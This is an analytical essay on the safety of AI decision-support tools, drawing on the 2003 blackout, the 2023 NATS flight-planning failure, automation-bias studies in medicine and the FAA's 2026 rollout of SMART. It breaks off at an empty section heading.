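If one recommendation in 100 is bad, and the guard independently misses one bad recommendation in 100, then one recommendation in 10,000 is bad and gets through. If half of the bad recommendations come from a faulty measurement that the guard also uses, the guard misses all of these, and about one recommendation in 200 is bad and gets through, roughly 50 times as many. Testing the adviser and the guard separately would not reveal this.

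Two failures that involved no AI show how this happens. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost the alarms its operators relied on to tell them when equipment failed or exceeded its limits. The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, lost its state estimator and contingency analysis the same afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported both failures.

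FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14. The operators got no warning, because the system had no alarm to signal that its alarms had failed. When the main server failed at 14:41, a backup automatically took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen. Meanwhile, power lines were touching overgrown trees and disconnecting. Neighbouring organisations phoned to report trouble, but the operators discounted these reports because their own outdated information suggested that nothing was wrong.

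MISO's trouble had started at 12:15, when its state estimator gave a poor result because its data did not show that a line was out of service. An analyst corrected this and got a good result by about 13:00. The analyst had turned off the automatic five-minute runs while working on the problem, forgot to turn them back on, and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40. By then another line was out, and the estimator could not reach a solution because it had the wrong status for that line too. The loss of the second line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and contributed to the blackout only by keeping MISO's tools out of action. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrolled cascade began.

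Only the failure of FirstEnergy's two servers was strictly a common-cause failure. MISO's tools failed for unrelated reasons but were out long enough for the two failures to overlap. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects the alarm processor's failure as an explanation. FirstEnergy, for example, did not routinely run its own contingency analysis. A control room that relies on an independent check needs someone assigned to notice when that check stops working.

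The second event began at 08:32 on 28 August 2023 with a single flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), software at NATS searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It accepted only points in the airline's original plan, so it rejected two candidates before choosing DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered.

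The software shut itself down, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup then received the same flight plan, ran the same software and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, which protected them against hardware faults but not against an error in the software they shared.

The shutdown worked as a guard, because no bad data reached controllers and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. But the fallback was weak, because staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, whereas the software typically handled 800 in a busy hour. NATS eventually cut the number of departures it would accept from European airports to 30 an hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

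The faulty plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so every attempt to reconnect the system sent the same plan and shut it down again. NATS did not call the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate names, but the supplier missed the requirement during coding. The 2018 version had contained a separate test that would have sent this plan to staff and kept the system running. The supplier left that test out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS learned only later that it had existed. Both companies argued that they could not reasonably have foreseen such an unusual flight, and NATS pointed out that the system had processed over 15 million plans without this problem. But even 15 million independent successes would be compatible with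 a failure rate of one in five million, and one failure was enough to stop the whole system.

### Does the AI's own reliability still matter?

The Simplex architecture is appealing because, for a narrow hazard, a guard that blocks every dangerous output makes the AI's error rate almost irrelevant to safety. For example, a learned traffic light controller could call for conflicting greens all day without causing a collision between the two streams. However, the junction would flash red all day, so the city would still need a reliable controller.

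The argument is much weaker when the guard and the adviser share data, because both can then make the same mistake. Separate measurements and independently written software would help, but both cost money. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, and told the UK Civil Aviation Authority that cost was the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere.

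A guard also offers no protection when the harm comes from doing nothing. By about 15:46 on the day of the 2003 blackout, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried this, and it might already have been too late. If an AI adviser had failed to suggest the cut, a guard would have had nothing to check. A guard with a simple rule against disconnecting customers would have blocked the right advice.

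Blocking a treatment can also put patients at risk, because clinical care has no safe fallback like a traffic signal that flashes red until a technician arrives. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a near-total block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it, although none came to harm.

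Frequent blocking also encourages staff to bypass the guard. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. Overriding an alert did not always mean ignoring it, since the most common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the US primary care clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, but others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

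A better AI can make this problem worse. Suppose an adviser makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are bad. The guard blocks 90 of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones, or 198, so about 69% of its blocks are mistakes. If the developer then cuts the number of bad recommendations to ten, the guard blocks nine of them but still wrongly blocks about 200 good ones, so 96% of its blocks are mistakes. If staff respond by overriding every block, all ten bad recommendations get through, as many as before the AI improved. The organisation therefore has to retune the guard whenever the adviser changes. EUROCONTROL similarly recommends analysing each conflict alert and using the unjustified ones to adjust the settings.

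EUROCONTROL also tells air traffic organisations to ignore conflict alerts when they calculate how many aircraft a sector can handle, so that the alerts add safety and are not used to justify more traffic. The equivalent rule for AI would set the adviser's accuracy requirement as if the guard did not exist. The rule makes sense for guards that only warn, and for hospital checks that never test the diagnosis. It is too strict for a verified power-flow check that can block a switching plan, because such a check is meant to make an unverified model usable.

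## Whether human review catches the system's errors

If a guard misses an error or cannot check the advice, the person who reads the advice is the last safeguard. GridOptions, Penda's AI Consult and the FAA's SMART all leave the decision to that person, and the FDA exempts some clinical software partly because a professional can review the basis of its advice. How well this review protects against errors depends on how often people notice wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

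### A model of joint error

Let a be the AI's error rate, m the chance that the person goes along with wrong advice, and r the chance that the person errs despite right advice. The share of decisions that end in error is then:

joint error = a · m + (1 − a) · r

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 8% of decisions wrong. With the AI, the doctor accepts 60% of its wrong advice (m = 0.6) and makes a mistake in 2% of the cases where the advice is right (r = 0.02).

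| AI's error rate | Wrong advice the doctor accepts | Errors despite right advice | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 1.7% | 10.7% |

The doctor makes fewer errors with the AI than without it if the AI is wrong less than about 10.3% of the time. Above that rate, the doctor would do better alone.

At an AI error rate of 5%, the doctor's review barely reduces the number of errors, correcting two in every 100 decisions and introducing 1.9 new ones. At 1%, the doctor introduces more errors than they correct. At 15%, the doctor corrects six errors and adds 1.7, but still does worse than when working without the AI.

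The formula simplifies by assuming that anyone who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer. It also treats m and r as constants, although both vary with the person, the case and the time available. For an alert system, "wrong advice" includes silence when an alert was needed, which people may handle quite differently from a false alarm. Most experiments test only how people respond to wrong advice they can see, a limitation that *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) acknowledges in its own design.

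### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case, but researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

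Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss might have been larger if all of them had read the advice. The comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so the trial does not show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone.

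*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Spanish simulation in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only a randomly chosen subset. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% where the doctor could not.

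Doctors therefore made many of the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestion. Seeing the suggestion could explain only the 17-point difference, and even that might be chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). An evaluator who measures m without a comparison group will blame the software for errors the doctors would have made anyway. The cause matters less for a safety case, because a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI is a weak check on it either way.

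The assistant helped overall. The share of consultations in which the doctor included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors could not look anything up. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Experienced reviewers are better at catching a system's errors, but they can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,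 accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the later errors harder to catch. In experiments with other tasks, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people accepted wrong advice most often when they rated their trust in the AI at 9 or 10. Staff in a hospital or control room could come to trust a tool this much after it has worked well for months.

Other groups have resisted bad advice better. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the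 US Military Academy in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. No single value of m therefore fits every profession and task.

Reviewers may not learn to spot a faulty system with practice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI told physicians that some fictitious patients were highly sensitive to a treatment and others were not. The physicians then treated the patients one after another and saw the results. Both groups responded equally well, but the physicians still struggled to learn that the AI's classification was wrong.

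Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some specialists received a language model's assessment before seeing the patient. If they had copied it, their notes should have looked different from those of colleagues without the chatbot. Researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show how often they caught a wrong one.

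### Explanations help less than expected

Doctors who can see why a model reached its answer might notice when the reason is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, before language models were common in hospitals. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases with the help of AI predictions, and some, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of images. Some models were sound and others were deliberately biased.

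Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they used a sound model with explanations. With a biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which revealed the fault. Too few clinicians recognised that such features were irrelevant and then distrusted the whole prediction.

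Explanations may also add little when the model is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, but this further increase was not statistically significant. These results weaken the argument that a tool should be exempt from outside assessment if it provides explanations.

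### Right advice that people ignore

The model's other term, r, covers good advice that goes unused. In a 2024 trial, 50 US physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Much of what GPT-4 could have contributed did not reach the physicians' final answers, either because they rejected it or did not ask the right questions.

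Alerts can also cause alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less and less to alerts because so many earlier ones were false or unimportant. The time it takes to respond makes this understandable. The Tufts preprint on Epic's second sepsis model found roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. If a nurse spent five minutes on each alert, finding one patient with sepsis would take just over two hours.

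Hospitals often measure alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss. At the Saudi hospital, staff overrode 92.2% of drug interaction alerts. But many overrides are appropriate, so someone has to review the individual decisions to distinguish fatigue from good judgement.

An expert panel in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult considered 72% of clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified. Fatigue may be only part of the reason. Agweyu and colleagues report that the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so clinicians had to deal with warnings in the time they already had.

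### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely works without AI may become worse at the task and so less able to notice the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. In unaided colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and about 22% afterwards.

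Critics pointed out that the study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, without randomly assigning patients or doctors. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so tired doctors could have missed more growths without losing any skill. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

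If skill loss does occur, it can make a poor tool look useful. In the earlier example, the doctor and an AI with a 15% error rate had a joint error rate of 10.7%, worse than the doctor's unaided 8%. Suppose that after two years the doctor's unaided error rate has risen to 11%. The hospital again compares the doctor's error rate with and without the AI and finds that the AI now helps, even though the tool has not improved and patients are worse off than before the hospital bought it.

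Mussi and colleagues argue that AI for grids, railways and air traffic must preserve human skills as it takes over mental work. One way is to schedule regular sessions without the software, which would keep staff in practice and show whether their unaided performance was declining.

### Controllers and grid operators

Clinicians have taken part in far more of these experiments than control room staff have. In air traffic control, neither the ISA simulations nor the exam for Hawk and Falcon tested whether controllers would catch wrong advice.

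In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) formally evaluated GridOptions in TenneT's control room with all eight of the senior operators who use it. The operators scored 90 out of 100 for completing 11 set tasks and 69 for trust in AI. Three of them also rated usability at 92 and workload at zero.

These scores show that operators can use the screens easily. The assigned tasks tested whether operators could find the right table or diagram, not whether they would reject a bad schedule. The researchers acknowledge that the AI never offered a poor solution. Two of the three operators who rated workload had been chosen for their excellent results in the first round.

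In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last step, in which they open a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches will move, because they already knew the answer. This is probably harmless for a familiar schedule. But if a software fault attached the wrong switching actions to a familiar schedule, the drawing is where an operator would see the error. A better test would include a few such faults and count how many the operators find.

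### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision support should not start with a recommendation, because a person who sees one tends to fixate on it and look for reasons to agree. Experts usually use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence for and against each. Miller therefore proposes "evaluative AI", which supplies that evidence without making a recommendation. A diagnostic tool of this kind would list the evidence for and against pneumonia, then do the same for a blood clot.

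In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. The AI was wrong on half of the houses.

| | AI's answer with evidence | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|
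| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Chose a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |

Evaluative AI led to better-calibrated decisions overall and took no longer. However, half of the AI's answers were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept in any tool it buys. With these percentages in the joint error formula, evaluative AI reduces joint error from about 46% to 39% when the AI's error rate is 50%. When the AI's error rate is 5%, it raises joint error from about 21% to 26%, because people reject more good advice than bad. The two designs break even when the AI is wrong about 24% of the time. Professionals would probably produce different figures, but evaluative AI is still likely to protect most when the AI is unreliable, and with an accurate tool it may cause more errors than it prevents.

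It can also mislead people in its own way. For one house, all the evidence pointed to the wrong price, and everyone followed it.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people call up evidence for and against a judgment. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could call up the evidence were the least accurate of the five groups on average, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. They also took about ten seconds longer per decision than people without AI. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round, even though more accurate estimates earned them more money.

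GridOptions' developers describe it as evaluative AI. These two experiments only weakly support the benefits the developers claim for this approach, because the results disagree and neither experiment involved grid operators. TenneT's operators know much more about how to weigh the options than the participants did, so the approach may well suit them better. Nobody has yet published a test of it with wrong advice.

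The approach also needs time. Miller recommends it for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) concludes from sessions in TenneT's control room that operators need sets of plans when they look a day ahead, but a single plan when a line has just failed. The operator would therefore be back to accepting or rejecting one answer in an emergency, when a wrong recommendation is most dangerous.

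### Judging first, showing doubt and making time

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This prevents the advice from shaping their first impression, and any disagreement prompts a second look. Miller summarises experiments in which such measures slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least of the designs they tried. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who used AI advice less after judging first, even though the AI was more accurate.

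Comparing a person's first judgement with the AI's answer cannot reveal a mistake that both make. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people's first judgement agreed with the AI in about 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so no disagreement prompted them to look again.

Software can also show how reliable each answer is likely to be. A 2026 trial gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, together with a score and a traffic-light symbol for each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

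This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because the participants were doctors and the advice contained serious errors. The main doubt concerns the traffic light, whose colour came from the average rating of three other language models. Those models may easily detect errors planted by a researcher, but they may be much worse at detecting ChatGPT's own errors if they tend to make the same mistakes. A follow-up trial should use errors that ChatGPT makes by itself.

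Training reviewers is the usual remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still scored 14 points lower. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether training reduced the loss. Practice at finding AI errors in realistic cases may also matter more than lectures about them.

The rationale for limiting workload is clearer than the experimental support for it. Air traffic organisations already apply such limits. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that airspace capacity depends on how much work controllers can sustain. A hospital could apply the same principle to reviewing AI advice. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. For a clinician with 30 patients at 11 minutes each, that would add about 35 minutes to the day. If a clinic introduced such a tool without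 reducing the number of patients, staff would have to find this time somewhere, most easily by spending less time reviewing the AI's advice.

### What the reviewer adds, and who takes the blame

The best argument for human review is that people know things that are missing from the software's data. Mussi and colleagues describe train dispatchers who check an AI's plan against such information. A grid operator may know that a protest is blocking the road to a substation, and a nurse can see that a patient looks much worse than an hour ago. In most of the clinical experiments, the doctor and the AI work from the same written case, so the experiments may underestimate what a reviewer contributes at the bedside.

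Critics reply that many reviewers have neither extra information nor time to use it, and that their main function is to take responsibility. This is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), an essay on design lessons from aviation, cites the idea. The liability problem that ISA's assessors raised is an example.

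Reviewers' own accounts cannot settle whether human review catches the system's errors, because people who accept a wrong answer without noticing have nothing to report. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, most participants insisted that they made the decisions themselves. Three admitted that the AI's answer had nearly swayed them in one case.

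An organisation can test whether a particular reviewer is a real safeguard by planting errors in simulated shifts and counting how many the staff catch. If they catch all of 30 independent errors, the miss rate m is below about 10% with 95% confidence. The errors have to be as rare as in normal work, because people who encounter a mistake in every second case soon start looking for mistakes. At a realistic rate of one in 50, a test with 30 errors needs 1,500 cases. A hospital or utility that cannot spare the staff time for this should not claim in its safety case that human review will catch the errors.

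## Introducing a system in stages, and the FAA's SMART

An organisation that does not yet know how well its staff will catch bad advice can at least limit the harm while it finds out. It can run the system silently at first, then let a few teams use it, and only later give it to everyone.

### From shadow mode to full use

Shadow mode, in which staff never see the output, can reveal problems that do not show up in old records, such as laboratory results that reach the model too late. It also makes a sepsis alert easier to evaluate, because an alert that nobody sees cannot influence which patients count as having sepsis.

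Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert silently for three months. It decides beforehand that the alert must flag at least 60% of sepsis cases before a clinician orders treatment, and that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above that figure. During the trial, 200 patients develop sepsis and the alert flags 130 of them in time. That is 65%, but the interval runs from about 58% to 71%, so the alert does not pass. To pass at the same success rate, it would have needed nearly twice as many cases. Without a rule set in advance, a manager who had already paid for the software could have called 65% a success.

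A silent trial cannot show what staff do with the advice. To learn that, the organisation has to let a few wards or control rooms use the system while the others carry on as before for comparison. Limited use also limits how many people a fault can affect, but it can miss problems of scale, such as the delays that heavy use caused in Penda's AI Consult. Several control centres acting on the same wrong forecast could also cause trouble that one centre alone would not.

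A staged launch tests a system only if a bad result would stop the launch. The organisation has to choose its measures before it sees any results, since it could otherwise pick the ones that looked best. It also needs a threshold for moving to the next stage and a rule for stopping, such as suspending the tool after one serious error that staff failed to catch. Someone who did not build, buy or promote the system should decide whether to proceed or stop.

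### What SMART predicts and who reviews it

The FAA introduced its traffic planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), in stages in the autumn of 2026. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation announced on 22 June that the FAA had chosen Air Space Intelligence to supply Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace the FAA's decades-old traffic flow software, and SMART, an enhancement within FMDS. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) puts the contract at $875 million over 12 years. The FAA decided to try SMART with airlines while the rest of FMDS was still in development.

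SMART combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed capacity, from hours to weeks ahead, and recommends other routes or departure times. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes this as identifying "potential conflicts", meaning clashes between schedules, routes and capacity, not two aircraft on a collision course. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, makes the same distinction in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. The tool is for traffic managers, not the controllers who keep aircraft apart.

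Some lawmakers fear that SMART could "hallucinate" safety-critical information. People mostly use that word for generative AI, but Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, reports that SMART uses predictive machine learning instead. A predictive model is unlikely to generate text about a runway closure that doesn't exist, but its forecasts could still be wrong. For example, it could predict a gap between two storms that closes before the aircraft get there.

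Several people see each recommendation before a flight changes course. According to AVweb, FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's output and forward recommendations to the national Command Center in Virginia, which sends them to local air traffic facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them. The airline can then accept or refuse the new route (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

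The four reviews protect much less if all the reviewers rely on the same forecast. An airline dispatcher with separate weather data is probably the most independent of the four. That check may be weaker at Alaska Airlines and some other carriers, whose dispatchers use Flyways AI, a product similar to SMART from the same company. If the two products share data or methods, a dispatcher who checks a SMART route in Flyways might get the same mistake from both.

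### From three airports to 22 centres

In June, the FAA planned to begin with high-altitude airspace and expand as it validated the process, according to Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. On 21 September it started limited use of SMART around the three main airports serving Washington. FedScoop reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised at the launch to "slow roll" the tool and spoke of gradual improvement by the following summer. The FAA added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. On 10 November it extended SMART to all 22 of its air route traffic control centres, which cover the country's en-route airspace.

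That was 50 days into what lawmakers describe as a planned 90-day validation period, which would have ended on 20 December. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines, so the FAA may see the expansion as widening the test rather than cutting it short. But the lawmakers had understood that the 90 days would come before any nationwide use.

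House Democrats had objected to SMART from the start. On 9 October more than two dozen of them asked the FAA to pause it, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They asked whether the FAA had formally decided to put the tool into service, whether anyone had completed and signed a safety risk document, and how SMART performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked who would run the 90-day evaluation, which measures would count as success, and how the FAA recorded when staff overrode a recommendation.

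Four days later, 23 Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART and FMDS. MeriTalk reports that they want the GAO to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments, its plans for testing and certifying the systems, and its staff training. They also want the GAO to establish whether the FAA has measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability. They set no deadline.

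After the nationwide expansion, 24 Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They called SMART a "largely untested system" and asked for the data behind its validation, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA said it would respond to them directly. An independent assessor would ask most of the same questions, though some hostility is to be expected because all the signatories belong to the opposition party.

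### What 180 reroutes show

When the FAA announced the expansion, it credited SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights, AVweb reports. The new routes saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. The number of rerouted flights later passed 200.

This is some evidence that SMART can find better routes. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because nobody can observe how long a flight would have taken on a route it did not fly. The figures also leave out the recommendations that people rejected, which may have been worse than the ones they accepted.

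The flights were not independent trials either. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights in Atlanta alone accepted SMART reroutes around weather on 4 November. If the FAA counts reroutes in the same way, those flights made up about a sixth of the total.

Delta also said that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. That 86% acceptance rate could mean that the advice was good or that managers seldom questioned it. Experiments on human review suggest that the only way to tell is to check how reviewers handle bad advice.

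None of these figures measures safety. If none of the 180 reroutes contributed to a dangerous situation, the true rate could still be as high as one in 60 at 95% confidence, even assuming the reroutes were independent. The FAA could learn more by counting how often a reroute pushed a sector above its capacity, or how often controllers had to reverse one. It could also compare losses of separation in the sectors that received extra traffic with those elsewhere, but such events are rare, so the comparison would take much longer.

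The small number of reroutes is also a problem. With fewer than four a day over the first 50 days, SMART was unlikely to crowd any sector, but on a day of widespread storms it might recommend the same gap to a hundred flights. A useful intermediate stage would have been heavy use in one region during bad weather, with observers at the centres that received the diverted traffic. The October expansion to the south-east could have been that stage, but the FAA extended the tool nationwide within weeks.

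### Whether a planning tool can affect safety

The FAA's main answer to safety concerns is that SMART plays no part in keeping aircraft apart. Bedford told the subcommittee that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, and that controllers retain authority over separation, according to MeriTalk. If so, a fault in SMART cannot corrupt a controller's radar display or send an instruction to a pilot. If SMART stops working, managers can fall back on the older tools that it runs alongside. (The FAA will have to reconsider that fallback once FMDS has replaced them.)

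This is a good argument against the most alarming scenarios, but it does not cover indirect harm, such as a bad forecast that overloads a sector and its controller. The FAA itself claims an indirect benefit, stating in the fact sheet that controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft and that "SMART helps them do that." A planning tool that can help controllers in this way can presumably also make their work harder when it is wrong.

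As an example of the possible benefit, Bedford described a storm near Washington that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this claim by replaying the day, if SMART received only the data available before the storm arrived. It would also need to replay days without a storm to see how often SMART would have moved flights unnecessarily.

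Whether SMART only plans also affects which federal rules apply to it. The lawmakers' October letter cites a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies have to test such AI before deployment, train its operators and obtain an independent review of its likely effects. The lawmakers asked whether the Transportation Department had classed SMART as high-impact and, if it had not, requested the written decision. A tool that only recommends routes arguably does not control anything. As with Europe's definition of a safety component, the classification depends largely on whether the test is who issues the final instruction or what happens when the advice is wrong.

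### Consultation and training

On launch day, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The union does not seem to oppose the idea. In April its president, Nick Daniels, had said that controllers lacked a system to help manage the national airspace before the day begins, AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports.

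Leaving controllers out of the tests makes problems harder to spot, because controllers know which sectors become difficult in certain winds and would be the first to notice if reroutes kept arriving at a bad moment. Airline dispatchers also have to deal with the results. Jim Starnes, who speaks for a dispatchers' union, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the effect of SMART "remains to be seen".

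Accounts differ on how staff were prepared for SMART. Davis reports that, according to federal officials, SMART went through phased operational testing, employee training and assessments before it was used outside the Washington area. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that several sources told the lawmakers that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. Both accounts could be true if the FAA trained the traffic managers who use SMART but not the controllers who handle the rerouted flights. Those controllers may not need training on software they don't use, but they would still need to know why traffic was arriving by an unusual route and how to report a problem with it.

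Such reports matter a great deal in a staged launch, because many early faults are found only when someone complains. The November letter cites reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. If staff believe this, whether or not it happened, a first month with few complaints is weak evidence that the tool is working well.

Rep. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, argued at the time of the hearing that if SMART really left controllers' work unchanged, the unions would be saying so too, and that "we are hearing the opposite". The controllers' union was more guarded in its September statement. It had not seen the tests, and said it could not assess the effect.

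### The ground stop of 13 November

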